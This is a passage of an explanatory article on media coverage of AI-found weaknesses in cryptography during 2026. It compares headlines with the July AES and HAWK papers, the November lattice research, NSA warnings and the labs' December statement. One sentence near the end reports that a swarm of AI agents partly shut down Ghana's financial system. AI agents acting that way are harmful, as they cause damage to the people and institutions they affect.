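That number describes people who share links, who aren't typical readers, and the study focused on news and politics on a single site several years before Mythos existed. Some people may also have read an article elsewhere before sharing it. But if even half that proportion shared the July stories without opening them, a good share of the audience saw only a headline, a picture and perhaps a line of description, and missed the careful second paragraphs.

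This explanation has the most support of those considered here. It fits all the episodes since 2011, including the one where the university wrote its own title, and it doesn't require anyone to have misunderstood the research. It explains how a false claim could reach people, but not how many of them believed it.

### What did people believe in July?

No published survey seems to have asked people in July or August 2026 whether they thought AES had been broken. The headlines don't show what readers believed, because people often skip, doubt or forget headlines. The remaining evidence is scattered comments from people who chose to write them, who may not represent readers in general.

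None of the visible comments on Slashdot took the story to mean that AES as people use it had been broken. One commenter, whose post received the site's top score of five, pointed out that the best attacks were on reduced-round versions, which nobody deploys, but worried that such work might one day lead to attacks on the full cipher. Another compared the result to outrunning Usain Bolt by redefining the metre and the second.

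At least one person didn't understand why researchers would test a weaker cipher, or what breaking it could teach them about the stronger one. Others had to explain the practice. The exchange suggests that the phrase "weakened version" can leave even an interested reader unsure what happened.

Most of the mistakes in the thread understated the result. One commenter called it mere code optimization, although the speedup depended on a new mathematical idea. Another supposed the attack was new only because no competent cryptographer would have tried such a target, but cryptographers had been attacking seven-round AES for many years. After someone posted the paper's abstract, a third commenter got it about right, saying that seven-round AES was now "8 bits more broken than it already was" and that the safety margin was unchanged.

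Other discussions were smaller and similar in tone. A commenter on the forum Tildes thought the results were real and academically interesting but didn't affect practical security, and worried only that Anthropic hadn't worked with a cryptographer from the start. On another forum, a user called urushitan linked to Anthropic's announcement as a replacement for "this sensationalized drivel", and 12 people approved. Neither of the two readers who commented on Schneier's July post mentioned any danger to AES. One was struck by the cost and amused by the model's reluctance to try.

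On the cryptography mailing list where Callas objected to the word "weakened", Jerry Leichter had introduced the *Times* story as being about a faster attack on a weakened version of AES and asked for a more technical account. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied with links to Anthropic's post and Green's.

These people are a poor sample of the public. They read technical forums, many knew what a round was, and someone who believed a frightening headline had little reason to write about it there. Green mentioned that a few people online had asked what the results meant. That shows some uncertainty, but it doesn't show what they feared.

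The comments under Tyson's 2024 article show that a technical audience can be divided. One reader complained that the title promised a crack while the article offered "almost, maybe". Another was already discussing the equipment that would have to be thrown away once AES-256 fell, and a third thought that a quantum computer with about a thousand qubits, its basic units, could crack any encryption in use. Nothing like the last comment appears in the July 2026 discussions described here, but none of them took place under one of the false headlines. The beliefs of people who saw "Anthropic AI cracks encryption standard" in a list of stock-market news would matter most, but nobody asked those people what they believed.

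## Did later discoveries bear out the alarm?

Later discoveries bore out the fear that AI would soon find weaknesses in cryptography that people use, but not the claim that it had cracked AES. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. It was already clear from the July papers that AI had not cracked AES, and nothing made public in November or December changes that.

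### A link with no explanation

On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI labs would soon announce a theoretical breakthrough in attacking cryptography that would pose no immediate threat to systems in use. He had no specific information about rumours of something more dangerous. The next day *The Guardian* described such rumours and said that no company had confirmed them. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, Elon Musk wrote that weekend that he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab could break RSA-2048, the widely used version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

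On Sunday 29 November Stephen Weis, a co-author of Anthropic's HAWK paper, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group without explaining why. The group's 21 volunteers, who include Matthew Green, review new attacks and advise on how to disclose a break. Because the site listed a statement as "forthcoming", Weis, an Anthropic employee, seemed to be hinting at an emergency. *Has AI Cracked Banking & Bitcoin Encryption?*, in India's Free Press Journal, reported that his one-line post had set off fears for online banking, payments and cryptocurrencies.

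Weis had used Claude in September to help factor RSA-896, a public challenge number of 896 bits, which added to the suspicion. The job took thousands of idle chips but no new mathematics, and the computation required rises so steeply with the number's size that the result doesn't make 2,048-bit keys practical to break. Weis soon explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the post was not "any sort of announcement or intentional vague post".

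The Free Press Journal posed its headline as a question and answered in the next line that no public evidence supported the claims. It also explained that a break of RSA would not directly apply to Bitcoin's signatures, which use elliptic curves. In CyberScoop, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) cited the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat. Coinbase also mentioned AI-assisted research that had found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature design before deployment. This was presumably the HAWK attack, and Coinbase's short description of it was better than those in most July headlines.

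These reports were right about the public evidence, but that evidence was a less reliable guide than in July, when Anthropic released its papers and code. *The New York Times* later reported that Anthropic had known since at least October about a weakness it had kept private. Reuters reported on 30 November that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the separate rumour about RSA-2048, and none of the official statements issued by 5 December confirmed it.

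### The papers of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, which HAWK and several of NIST's post-quantum standards use. The most prominent result is a theoretical attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes schemes more efficient. The attack requires a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no improved attack on any mainstream lattice scheme that could be run on ordinary computers.

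The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its statement on these papers, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day. According to the group, the new attack takes vastly more computation against NIST's standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. By comparison, trying every key of AES-128, which is also infeasible, takes 2^128 encryptions.

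The new attack is less effective than the old ones at the sizes people use. It matters because if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter for schemes in use. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and standardizing more schemes based on other kinds of mathematics.

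News coverage soon used the word "cracked" again. The web address of a *Guardian* story published that day includes "anthropic to announce it has cracked encryption designed to protect against quantum computers". Mark (2026) added "cracking data encryption" to the headline of *Anthropic finds weakness in quantum cryptography* on the Investment Watch Blog. No one had cracked any data encryption, and the headline also names the wrong field. Quantum cryptography uses quantum physics to protect messages, whereas post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers.

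By contrast, Otto's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, continues "not a reason to worry", which was good advice about these papers. Anthropic wrote that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". *Feds*, an article by Matishak and Martin (2026) for the security news site The Record, described a backlash from experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away and that RSA was unaffected.

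### Two US warnings on one day

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies wrote in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In a separate notice that day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and wrote of a "significant threat".

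*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile these two notices. But a threat can be significant without being immediate, especially to people who must keep secrets for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a technology blog post, quotes the full sentence containing "significant threat", which also puts the new discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". The Rupture Brief left out that clause and applied "significant threat" to the discoveries alone.

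The NSA also told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies rely on. Matishak and Martin noted that the guidance does not call these methods broken or weakened. They also doubted that the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers, since the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged.

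That distinction was useful because many readers were hearing about the papers and the warning as a single story. The news aggregator Semblen combined them in *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade* and counted about 60 outlets covering the story by the evening of 3 December. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian also separated the two and complained that officials were explaining too little. NIST waited until late on 3 December to publish a short statement. It said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ones, but it named no affected algorithm.

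People who said they had been briefed, or who knew the agencies, gave the public different impressions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed receiving a briefing and wrote "Yes, it's a big deal." Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and considered them a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which could cost more than a planned one and bring down important systems.

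*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), published on 3 December, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. They were right that nobody had shown such a break, but two days later the labs confirmed that a real discovery was behind the warning.

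### What the labs confirmed on 5 December

In the joint statement, published on both companies' sites, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately "found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies had reported the findings to the US government. They confirmed that these were the discoveries in the 2 December announcement and said they were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

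They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not say which algorithms are affected or how much the weaknesses reduce the work of an attack. They are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to finish the most critical systems sooner. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. Bringing forward a large migration by years is far more expensive than issuing a reassuring statement, which suggests that the companies take the matter seriously, though outsiders can't tell from the new timetable how severe the weaknesses are.

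The quoted phrase in Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, sounds more ominous than it is. Every design flaw, including HAWK's, is present from the day someone finishes the design. The news was that someone had found these flaws. The phrase does help distinguish them from the software bugs that people associated with Mythos in April.

| Result | Made public in 2026 | Effect on cryptography in use | Method published |
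|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on seven-round AES-128 | 28 July | None | Yes |
| Attack on HAWK | 28 July | None, since HAWK was only a candidate | Yes |
| Attack on structured lattices | 30 November | Theoretical, and slower than earlier attacks at the sizes in use | Yes |
| Findings that the labs withheld | 2 and 5 December | Some weakened, with no immediate threat to the public according to the labs | No |

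The companies announced no pause in their research. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the NSA had instructed both labs to work closely with the agency on any further development of models that can break encryption. In their statement, the companies cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

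The government may still restrict the work. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on cryptography research that uses AI, including security clearances for the companies' staff. The NSA told the *Times* that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the labs on defence. If this research required clearances, outsiders would have even less chance to check a future announcement.

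### The report on elliptic curves

On 7 December the *Times* reported that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that includes Bitcoin's signatures and many of those on the web. This was the first major news report to name the affected cryptography, but it relied on anonymous sources. Tangermann summarized it for the science site Futurism. According to the sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI had replicated it in November. An attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer to exploit the weakness, but it affects only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography.

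In July the same newspaper had described seven-round AES as a "weakened version" of a widely used standard. The research papers gave the number of rounds, so readers could find out that this meant a shortened cipher that nobody used. Nobody has given the technical details behind the December phrase, so readers can't safely take it as either a reassurance or a warning.

Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) kept the qualification "weaker" in its headline, unlike Tangermann's article. Slashdot's summary then refers to "a version of" elliptic-curve cryptography and immediately mentions banking and web browsing, much as the July quotation from the *Times* did with AES. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) left "weaker" out of its headline but stated just below that the finding does not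 establish a breach of Bitcoin, bank transactions or communications systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had found weaknesses "separately", whereas the *Times*'s sources described OpenAI as replicating Anthropic's result. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since two teams can find the same thing independently, but the companies have withheld the dates that would help clarify what happened.

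The October date also bears on whether Anthropic was already withholding a worse finding in July, when it described the two published attacks as its strongest to date. If Anthropic identified the elliptic-curve weakness in October, as EconoTimes reported, this finding does not contradict the July description. Tangermann's summary leaves slightly more doubt because its wording, "since at least October", allows for an earlier discovery.

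### How the coverage compared with July's

July's false headlines reported a result on a weakened cipher as a break of the real one. A real discovery about cryptography in use followed in November and December, and headlines could overstate or understate it.

| Source | Headline | What the evidence supported | Headline on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, 1 December | "cracking data encryption" | A theoretical attack slower than existing ones | False |
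| Paoletto, 2 or 3 December | "Quantum Encryption Threat" | New discoveries by AI, in addition to the quantum threat | Misses the news |
| MacDonald, 5 December | Models found weaknesses in "the internet's encryption" | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Slightly too broad |
| Johnson, 6 December | Research presents no "immediate threat to the public" | The same, but also weaknesses in cryptography in use | Incomplete |
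| Tangermann, 8 December | A breakthrough "Threatens Today's Encryption" | A reported weakness in a weaker version of one family | Incomplete |
| Slashdot, 8 December | Flaw in "Weaker Version" of elliptic-curve cryptography | The same, from anonymous sources | Fair |

Futurism ran the most exaggerated headline about the government's warning, "NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols", on another story, which Tangermann links to. The NSA had not said so. In the rest of the headline, Futurism claimed that the agency had told "everyone" to drop compromised systems, but the NSA addressed its notice to the people who own, run or supply national security systems.

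In July, The Decoder's headline wrongly claimed that Mythos found vulnerabilities in algorithms "that secure the internet". By December the labs were using almost the same words about themselves, and a headline of that kind needed only a small correction. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) left out the word "some".

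Understatement was a bigger problem than in July. Paoletto's *Newsweek* article, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, explained that the discoveries added to existing concerns about quantum computers, but its headline mentioned only the quantum threat, which people had known about for decades. The discoveries made the NSA's warning unusual, and the article quoted the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who found such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

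Johnson's (2026) CyberScoop article, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, led with the companies' reassurance, and the line below the headline added that a "cryptography apocalypse is not imminent". Both are fair summaries of what the companies wrote. In July, a headline like this would have covered almost everything the public needed to know, but in December these lines left out the most important fact, which was that the research had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

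Axios gave the same article two very different headlines. The link-preview version, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), describes officials and labs working together to calm people's fears. The headline on the page is "AI labs confirm key encryption flaws". Both are defensible, and a reader's first impression would have depended on where the link appeared.

Other coverage abroad quickly turned to cryptocurrency. On 7 December the South Korean site Newsway published Lee Yoon-gu's article *AI가 비트코인을 해킹할 수 있을까?* ("Could AI hack Bitcoin?"; 이, 2026). Like the Free Press Journal's question a week earlier, the headline raises the fear without claiming that anything has happened.

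### What happened to the price of bitcoin

Caputo and colleagues wrote that a week of conflicting warnings had "rattled markets". Futurism went further with the headline "Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography". On 5 December, the day of the labs' statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. A rise of about 3% is small for bitcoin.

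The rumours and warnings may have pushed Bitcoin's price down, but it's hard to say by how much. The price often moves sharply for other reasons, and there was plenty of other bad news about computer security. In November researchers had used AI to find a critical flaw in the programming language Java, and the rush to fix it led to widespread outages. An attack by a swarm of AI agents had also partly shut down Ghana's financial system.

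The *Times* published its elliptic-curve report on 7 December, so it can't have caused any earlier losses. The most specific rumour of late November was about RSA, which Bitcoin doesn't use, though frightened traders may not have known or cared. Some people probably did lose money because they feared an attack, but a falling price isn't evidence that anyone can forge a Bitcoin signature.

### Was the worry reasonable in July?

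In July there were already good reasons to expect AI to find weaknesses in cryptography that people use. Anthropic had predicted such flaws, its model had made progress on several ciphers besides AES, and the former NSA lawyer Glenn Gerstell had given a similar warning. The first official confirmation that AI had found such weaknesses came four months later.

The two July results were weak evidence that AI might soon threaten deployed cryptography, though journalists who predicted this were making a reasonable guess. Reports that AI had cracked AES were wrong, and a discovery about different cryptography in the autumn doesn't change that.

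In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 29 July, Green was fairly hopeful about the timing because the world was already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to post-quantum schemes. Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, provided it didn't defeat all the replacements too. So far that hope has held up reasonably well. The labs say their private findings don't affect NIST's new standards, and the lattice attack is nowhere near practical. However, Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind several of those standards.

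The reassurance that the July results affected nothing in use was also true, and both Anthropic and eSecurity Planet had limited it to those results. Live Science's line that AI hadn't cracked the encryption protecting your bank account was easier to mistake for a lasting guarantee. As far as anyone has shown publicly, that line was still true in early December. But by then the public had to rely on the word of two companies and the governments they had briefed, whereas in July a reader could confirm it by checking how many rounds of AES the attack covered.
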